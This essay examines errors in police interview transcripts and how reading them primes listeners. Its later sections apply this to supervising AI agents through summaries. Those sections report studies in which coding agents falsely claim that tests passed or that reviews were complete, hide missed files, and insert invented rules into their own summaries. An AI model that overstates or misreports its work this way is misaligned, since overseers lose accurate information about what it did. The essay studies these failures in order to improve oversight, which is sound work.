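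They also had practical arguments for using transcripts. A murder suspect may talk to the police for hours over several days, and Sandhu estimated that playing it all would take three or four days of court time. Lawyers can cut a page of repetition from a transcript in minutes, even during a trial if the prosecution drops a charge. If how a suspect said something matters, either side can ask to play that passage. Both barristers said they always listen to the recording, and work through the night if a case arrives the night before.

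Haworth's experience as a barrister was different. The only time she had the chance to hear a recording, she had 30 minutes before the trial and a 15-minute walk to court, and the interview was 45 minutes long. She said things would have changed since. Fiona Rutherford of JUSTICE, who appeared with the barristers, thought such checks were impractical in magistrates' courts, where a prosecutor may have to prepare 15 cases for a day on which only three go ahead.

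The absence of appeals is weak evidence that transcripts are accurate. Somebody has to notice an error before there can be an appeal, and that is unlikely when the error is plausible and lawyers on both sides think they heard it too. Skinner's account of how transcripts are checked also describes the conditions for priming. Prosecuting counsel watches the video "with the transcript in front of us", begins to work out passages the typist had marked as inaudible, and agrees the new wording with the defense. The lawyers will often be right, because they know the case, but their agreement is not independent confirmation.

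The barristers and the linguists were partly talking about different recordings. Most police interviews take place in a quiet room with a microphone, so the lawyers' checks should catch many errors there. The strongest evidence against those checks comes from secret recordings and emergency calls, which the barristers hardly mentioned. But some errors get through with clearer speech too. In the York experiment, most people left "Yeah I know" uncorrected.

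The police witnesses were more worried than the barristers. Detective Inspector Richard Kempshall of the Metropolitan Police told the Public Services Committee that he regularly found errors in transcripts at court, even though the interviewer, a disclosure officer, prosecutors and the trial barrister should all have reviewed them by then. He had seen several in a trial the week before. He said that once one person has misheard something, everybody who reads it afterwards "hears that same problem", an effect that laboratory researchers call priming.

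His colleague Ben Stephenson explained why the officer who signs off a transcript may be no help. In ordinary cases, that officer often wasn't at the interview, which may have taken place months or years earlier. Such an officer can't remember the suspect's words and has only the recording and the transcript.

Kempshall wanted courts to play short clips of the important passages alongside the transcript. He had seen this reduce a four-hour interview to ten minutes, which answers much of the objection about time. Superintendent Mark Kenny of Greater Manchester Police preferred to decide case by case. He worried that playing the recording could be unfair to frightened or exhausted suspects, who may look worse on video than on paper. That is a real risk, but the jury would at least be misjudging the suspect's own behavior rather than a prosecutor's reading of it.

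Playing the recording helps only if jurors can hear it. Sandhu compared the sound in some courtrooms to sitting in a goldfish bowl, and Harrington reports that one jury could barely make out a recording played over loudspeakers. Bad speakers can make a clear recording indistinct and force jurors to depend on the transcript. Good headphones would be a cheap improvement. Harrington also recommends letting jurors replay recordings in the jury room.

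### What English police and courts do with speech recognition

A police typist in London needs about a day to transcribe 30 minutes of interview. In 2025, Kempshall's unit, which investigates homicide and other serious crime, was informally testing AI transcripts, which arrived much sooner but contained more errors than the typists' versions. The software struggled when several people spoke, and once added a third person to a conversation between two people. Police in Greater Manchester had looked at the technology and were not using it for transcripts. They had found too many errors, partly because of regional accents. The linguist James Tompkinson knew of five forces that had started to use automated transcription.

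Outside Kempshall's unit, the Metropolitan Police did not allow officers to make evidential transcripts with AI. But Stephenson said an officer could use the automatic transcript to write the summary that prosecutors read when deciding whether to charge somebody. A human typist then produces the transcript for trial. This protects the jury better than the suspect, because if the software turns a denial into a confession and the officer misses the error, the typist might not correct it until after the suspect has been charged.

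An early machine transcript can also influence the investigation. Harrington notes that some evidence storage systems can produce one at the click of a button, and warns that it could prime the officers on the case. A detective who reads a wrong line early on may later hear it on the recording, question a suspect about it and confirm it in the official transcript. The error would then look like the detective's own finding, and people might forget that it came from software.

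The committee wrote to Sarah Jones, a Home Office minister, and published its letter on December 2, 2025. The government's reply is dated February 10, 2026, according to the Public Services Committee. In June, Jones told Parliament in *Police* (2026) that decisions to adopt AI were operational matters for chief constables. That leaves the decision to each force, although the police witnesses had told the committee that national standards for transcription would help. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee reopened the question on November 25, when it began an inquiry into police technology. Its *New inquiry* (2026) lists note taking and transcription among the tasks for which police already use AI.

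Courts also need transcripts of their own hearings, mainly for appeals and for people who want to know what happened. In England and Wales, private companies produce them, and the public pays commercial rates. In *Trials* (Sackman, 2025), a justice minister told Parliament that the government is exploring AI to make transcripts faster and cheaper. Skinner said that courts already used AI to check word-for-word transcripts, and that lawyers then checked the result again. Rutherford thought quicker transcripts could help people appeal.

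These recordings should be much clearer than those from a bug in a car, so the case for using software is stronger. But Tompkinson was wary of any supplier's claim to be "90-whatever per cent accurate", because the figure depends on the speakers, the recordings and what counts as an error. Five hours of speech at 150 words a minute is 45,000 words, so even a transcript that was 98% accurate would have about 900 words wrong. Most of these errors would be harmless, but an appeal judge who was not at the trial could not spot the others from memory, and would need to know when to ask for the audio.

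### Would American tests of machine evidence help?

Federal courts in the United States start from much the same position as Australian courts. The rules of evidence generally require parties to use the original recording to prove what is on it. In the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, the model criminal jury instructions tell jurors that the recording is the evidence and that they should go by what they hear if the transcript differs.

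American judges have relied on similar checks. In *United States v. Robinson* (1983), a federal appeals court preferred that the two sides agree on a transcript. If they couldn't, it wanted the transcriber to vouch for the transcript and the judge to compare it with the tape. Its last choice was to give jurors both sides' versions. The linguists' objection applies to all of these methods, since the judge reads the transcript while checking it and jurors may read two.

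Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would hold some machine-generated evidence to the stricter standard for expert testimony. It would apply when a party offers the evidence without an expert witness, if the same evidence from a person would require one. The party would have to show that the evidence helps the jury, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Under the normal timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027, because the Supreme Court must adopt it and Congress must have time to object.

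The rule might not cover most machine transcripts. A lawyer could argue that a transcript handed out as a listening aid is not evidence, so there is nothing to test. The listening-aid doctrine, which is meant to limit a transcript's influence, could therefore exempt it from scrutiny. A lawyer could also argue that writing down ordinary speech takes no expertise. This argument is weak for indistinct audio, but courts have long treated understanding speech as something anybody can do.

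Even where the test applied, judges would mainly consider whether the software is reliable, not how its mistakes affect listeners. A program that makes plausible errors could pass as easily as one that produces obvious nonsense, although jurors are much more likely to think they hear the plausible errors on the tape.

Judges have some room to consider whether a transcript would mislead jurors, because evidence must help the jury and Rule 403 allows judges to exclude it if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. New Zealand's Supreme Court reasoned similarly when it kept the disputed breath in the Bain call from the jury. But when a judge plays the recording to decide whether the transcript would mislead jurors, the test again relies on a listener who has already read the transcript and may be influenced by it.

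A better test would use recordings of similar quality whose true wording is known and compare what people hear with and without the program's transcript. People with the transcript might get more words right overall but also adopt most of the program's errors. The judge would then know how much the transcript helps listeners and how much it misleads them.

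## What does this mean for people who oversee AI systems through written summaries?

Supervisors of AI agents, like criminal courts, usually have a record of what happened, but theirs is often too long to read. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to open files, run commands or search the web. The software around it logs each step. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analyzed 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 logged actions, while the median closing report made four claims. According to *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), users often see only the final report.

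### From the log to the reviewer

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair its payroll program and run all 40 tests. Two tests fail to start, and the log contains both error messages. The failure could disappear in four steps:

1. A subagent, which does part of the work for the main agent, runs the tests and reports that they passed.
2. The main agent runs out of room for the text it is working from, so it writes a summary ("Testing finished") and continues from that.
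3. The main agent tells the user, "The payroll program is fixed and all 40 tests pass."
4. Another model summarizes hundreds of such runs for a reviewer, who reads, "Payroll repair completed and verified."

There is some evidence for the early steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 mentions preliminary measurements suggesting that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined summaries that agents write for themselves mid-task. Between 1.2 and 2.4% contained a restriction nobody had imposed, and 0.1 to 1.3% contained a permission nobody had given. The true rates may be higher, because the AI readers that confirmed these errors saw only summaries that automatic rules had flagged. If each task had ten such summaries, each with an independent 2% chance of containing an invented rule, about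 18% of tasks would have at least one.

### What a summary can do to its reader

A reviewer who never opens the log may defer to the summary, as anyone who has only the text might. The reviewer may also be influenced by framing, meaning which facts the summary puts first and how it describes them. "Completed with minor warnings" and "Two payroll tests never ran" could describe the same run, but only the second would lead most reviewers to open the log.

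A reviewer who reads the summary first may interpret the log to fit it. Log entries are legible, so checking them is more like checking a transcript against clear audio than against a whisper. The reviewer is unlikely to see words that aren't there, but may skip the error messages or take "process ended" to mean that the tests finished normally. In its product-review experiment, *First Impressions* found that AI summaries influenced people more when they read them before the reviews than after. The reviews had a similar influence in either position, which suggests that the original can still correct a first impression if people read it.

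Someone who reads the log first and a wrong summary a few days later may misremember the log, as people in the memory experiments misremembered accidents. Both effects are inferred from studies of other kinds of material, because nobody seems to have tested them with agents' logs. A reviewer can also reopen the log if the company has kept it.

### How often do agents' reports differ from what they did?

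*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. Some of these claims may have been true or trivial, so the figure doesn't mean that 37% of the tasks failed.

In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted after a user objected, 69% overstated success. One agent told a user that its fix would create missing database tables before the program needed them. The user restarted the program and got the same errors, because the agent's code discarded every instruction that would have created a table. Users can object only to what they notice, so other kinds of false claim may be more common than this set suggests.

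Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give a similar example, in which an agent reported "All tests pass" although the log showed only text searches through the test files. They also found that the further an agent departed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work it had done. A supervisor most needs to hear about those departures, but a report that matches the plan gives the supervisor no reason to look for them.

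*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on tasks such as checking a billing program for security flaws. The agents had to review every file and report what they had covered. The study counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all 1,140 runs |
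|---|---|---|
| Agent covered every file | 366 | 32% |
| Agent missed files and disclosed it | 152 | 13% |
| Agent missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 19% |
| Agent missed files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 36% |

When the review was incomplete, the report was misleading 80% of the time. The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that covered every file failed to report 32% of the defects, compared with 58% for agents that falsely claimed a complete review and 77% for agents that admitted to gaps. But users of the agents that admitted to gaps at least knew that somebody still had to check.

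These rates should not be applied to agents' work in general, because they come from demanding tasks that Smyth and colleagues designed partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the problem. Results for the same model can also differ widely between tests. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that Claude Fable 5 produced dishonest summaries 4.6% of the time in Anthropic's own test of code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet in the file-review tasks, Fable 5 gave a misleading report in about three-quarters of its incomplete runs.

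Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish, because the people or models that grade them can't always tell a completed task from a convincing report. They did not test this explanation. In their experiments, agents that had to use subagents covered every file more often, but when they still missed some, they failed to disclose it in 83 to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

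Reports of a model's reasoning are harder to check than reports of its actions, which can be compared with a log. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some companies show users only a summary of it. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that such summaries were about a fifth as long as the full reasoning. One summary of a mathematical solution kept only the closing remarks about how to format the answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) reviews evidence that even the full reasoning can omit factors that affected the answer.

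### Can another model check the report?

A model that reads the log can catch many false claims. Yang and colleagues built a checker using GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and gave it each report with the preceding log. It scored 93% on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. The same model scored about 80% when they only asked it to find unfaithful claims, so accuracy depends heavily on telling the checker what to look for.

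Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had less success with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model. It marked 67% of a sample of 99 claims as supported by the log, whereas a person who checked them by hand accepted only 36%. A checker that approves too many claims is particularly risky, because its approval could make a reviewer trust a false report more than if nobody had checked it.

A reviewer who relies on summaries needs above all to know how many faults a checker misses, but this is also hard to measure. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used a model to search agents' logs for particular faults, and researchers then checked samples of the cases it had flagged. They agreed with 87 to 100% of its findings on three sets of tasks. They did not measure how many faults it had missed, because that would have meant searching long and complicated logs themselves.

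*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) considers the objection that using models to judge logs only moves the problem, since somebody must then check those models' judgments. It replies that imperfect analysis can still give useful information at a reasonable cost. That seems right as long as people don't treat the analysis as a substitute for the log. A short record also limits what anybody can check later. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) tested compact lists of agents' actions. The lists worked well when they kept recipients, amounts and file names, but failed for rules about the content of messages or when they didn't record who had acted.

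### Do people judge differently from summaries and from logs?

There is little direct evidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three small studies, with 12 people each, in which participants checked the work of a web-browsing agent. In one task, the agent had to compare the prices of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets. When it could not find the child's price, it often estimated one. Six participants were given an estimated price, and only three noticed. Several participants said they looked into the details only if something in the result seemed wrong.

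In the next study, participants saw the agent's work condensed in different ways. They recognized 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks also differed, so the displays may not explain the whole gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. An accurate summary of a sensible process can still hide a mistake in one step.

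The researchers then linked such a list to the full log. Participants correctly judged 77% of answers with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference that isn't meaningful in such a small study. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one.

Other displays have helped people understand logs. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered 95% of questions about agents' work correctly with a structured view and 76% with the ordinary log. The corresponding figures in *AgentGUI* (2026), from a test with eight people, were 93% and 80%. But on easier questions in *ReTrace* (2025), people did about as well with a model's raw reasoning (17 of 18 correct) as with two reorganized views of it (16 and 17). In all of these tests, people were given the questions, whereas a supervisor may not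 know there is anything to ask about.

People who have only the text can also be too suspicious. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), a small single-author study, ten volunteers judged from text alone whether an AI system had followed its instructions. They agreed with each other little more than they would by chance, and their majority verdict did not correctly identify any of the 15 responses that had complied. The task was deliberately difficult, but the result suggests that telling reviewers to distrust summaries won't help much unless they can also look at the log.

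These experiments can't show how much the summary itself changes people's verdicts, because none of them compared people who read only summaries with people who read full logs of the same runs.

### A thousand runs and one reviewer

Summaries let people cover far more transcripts than they could read. At five minutes each, a million transcripts would take one person about 40 working years. Anthropic used recursive summarization, in which a model summarizes transcripts and then summarizes the summaries, to inspect more than a million transcripts from the training of Claude Opus 5. This revealed a surprising number of cases in which the model being trained confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Experts also read transcripts themselves, but only hundreds of them.

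Suppose that 20 of 1,000 runs have a serious problem, and that the summaries omit a quarter of these problems. A reviewer who opens a log only when its summary looks odd can find at most 15 of the 20 problems, even if the reviewer always recognizes a problem once the log is open. If 49 of the 980 sound runs also have odd-looking summaries, the reviewer will open those logs too.

| Method | Full logs read | Problems found on average |
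|---|---|---|
| Summaries, if all 15 reported problems look odd | 64 | 15 |
| Summaries, if only nine of the 15 look odd | 58 | 9 |
| 100 logs chosen at random, no summaries | 100 | 2 |
| Nine odd-looking problems as above, plus 42 other logs chosen at random | 100 | 9.5 |

Using summaries to find problems works much better than reading logs at random. It would do worse only if fewer than two of the 15 reported problems looked odd. A random sample of 100 logs also has about a 12% chance of containing no problems.

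But a reviewer who reads only the summaries will never find the five omitted problems. If all five are of the same kind, such as tests that never ran, the reviewer may conclude that such problems don't occur. Reading a random 100 of the 985 logs whose summaries mention no problem gives a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 440.

It would take less work to plant known problems, as Smyth and colleagues did, and count how many appear in the summaries. If 30 of 40 appeared, the estimated omission rate would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 to 40%. This works only if the planted problems resemble real ones, including those that agents tend to leave out of their reports.

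Reviewers can also choose which logs to read using signs that don't depend on the summary. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends reading some logs in full and looking at runs with error messages, runs that nearly reached a limit and successes that took suspiciously few steps. In the payroll example, a search for error messages would find the two tests that never started. For the logs they read in full, reviewers could write down their own verdict before opening the summary, as forensic transcribers listen to a recording before seeing anyone else's transcript.
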